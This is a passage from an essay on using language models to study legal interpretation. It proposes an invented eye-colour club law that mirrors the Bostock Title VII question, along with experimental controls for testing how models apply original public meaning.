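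The answer options seem to matter. In *Prompting from the bench*, human participants could answer "can't decide", but the models had to say yes or no. Some apparent ambiguity collapse may therefore come from how the question was designed. A screening agent that can only stop or clear a file must likewise settle on one reading. With a third option, it could pass disputed files to the company's lawyers. This would work only if the agent were uncertain about the same files that lawyers dispute, and the results on legal philosophy give some reason to expect that.

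### A test for "because of sex"

None of these experiments put the question in *Bostock* to a model. Purushothama and colleagues list the case as an example of how much can depend on ordinary meaning, but they tested only insurance claims. Macleod's respondents could not know how the Court would rule, but current models were trained on text that reports the ruling. In a direct test, a model's answer that firing a gay man violates Title VII may therefore only repeat the Court's.

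An invented law with the same structure would avoid most of this. In a town where everyone has either brown or blue eyes, a law could forbid a club to expel a member "because of such individual's eye colour", and the club could expel anyone who marries a person with the same eye colour. If a researcher changes the colour of an expelled member's eyes but keeps the same spouse, the member stays in the club. If the researcher changes the member's eye colour but keeps the marriage a same-colour one, the club still expels the member. The example reproduces the two comparators of *Bostock* without the politics and, unless the model recognises the pattern, without the influence of its memory of the case.

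The researcher would tell each model only to apply the law's original public meaning, then add facts to the story one at a time. Each fact would resemble the evidence that one justice relied on.

| Fact added to the story | Justice whose evidence it imitates | Expected effect on a reader who accepts that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier decisions hold that "because of" requires only a but-for cause | Gorsuch | Favours the member |
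| When the law passed, the town punished same-colour marriage as a crime | Alito | Favours the club |
| Townspeople say that such members lose their places "for matching", never for their eye colour | Kavanaugh | Favours the club |

If the instruction determined which evidence counts, adding the same facts would change every model's verdict or none. If one model changed its verdict on learning of the old criminal law and another only on learning how the townspeople talk, the models would be applying different versions of textualism. A second stage would add a sentence that specifies the comparator. If the verdicts varied before that sentence and agreed after it, the sentence would have settled a question that the interpretive method left open.

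The earlier experiments suggest several controls. The researcher should run several current models many times each and ask the question in more than one form, for instance whether the club expelled the member because of eye colour and whether it would have expelled the same person with eyes of a different colour. The models should be allowed to answer that the law is unclear. They should also state which imagined member they compared with the real one, because identical verdicts can rest on different comparisons. People should answer the same questions in the same forms, unlike in the insurance study. An easy case, such as a member expelled for unpaid fees, would show whether a model can apply the law at all.

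The claim that the instruction leaves the answer open would fail this test if all the models gave the same verdict under every wording, and the added facts either changed no model's verdict or changed every model's verdict in the same way. "Apply the original public meaning" would then be a more definite instruction for these models than it has been for judges.

Researchers cannot use the invented law to test what readers in 1964 understood. Asking a current model directly is a poor substitute, because most of its training text is recent. Mirac Suzgun called this "The Temporal Mismatch Problem" in the title of a talk at a Stanford Law School conference. A researcher could instead train a model only on text from before July 1964, when Title VII became law. That model could not know how the Court ruled, but it would have the same gaps as a corpus of published writing from the time.
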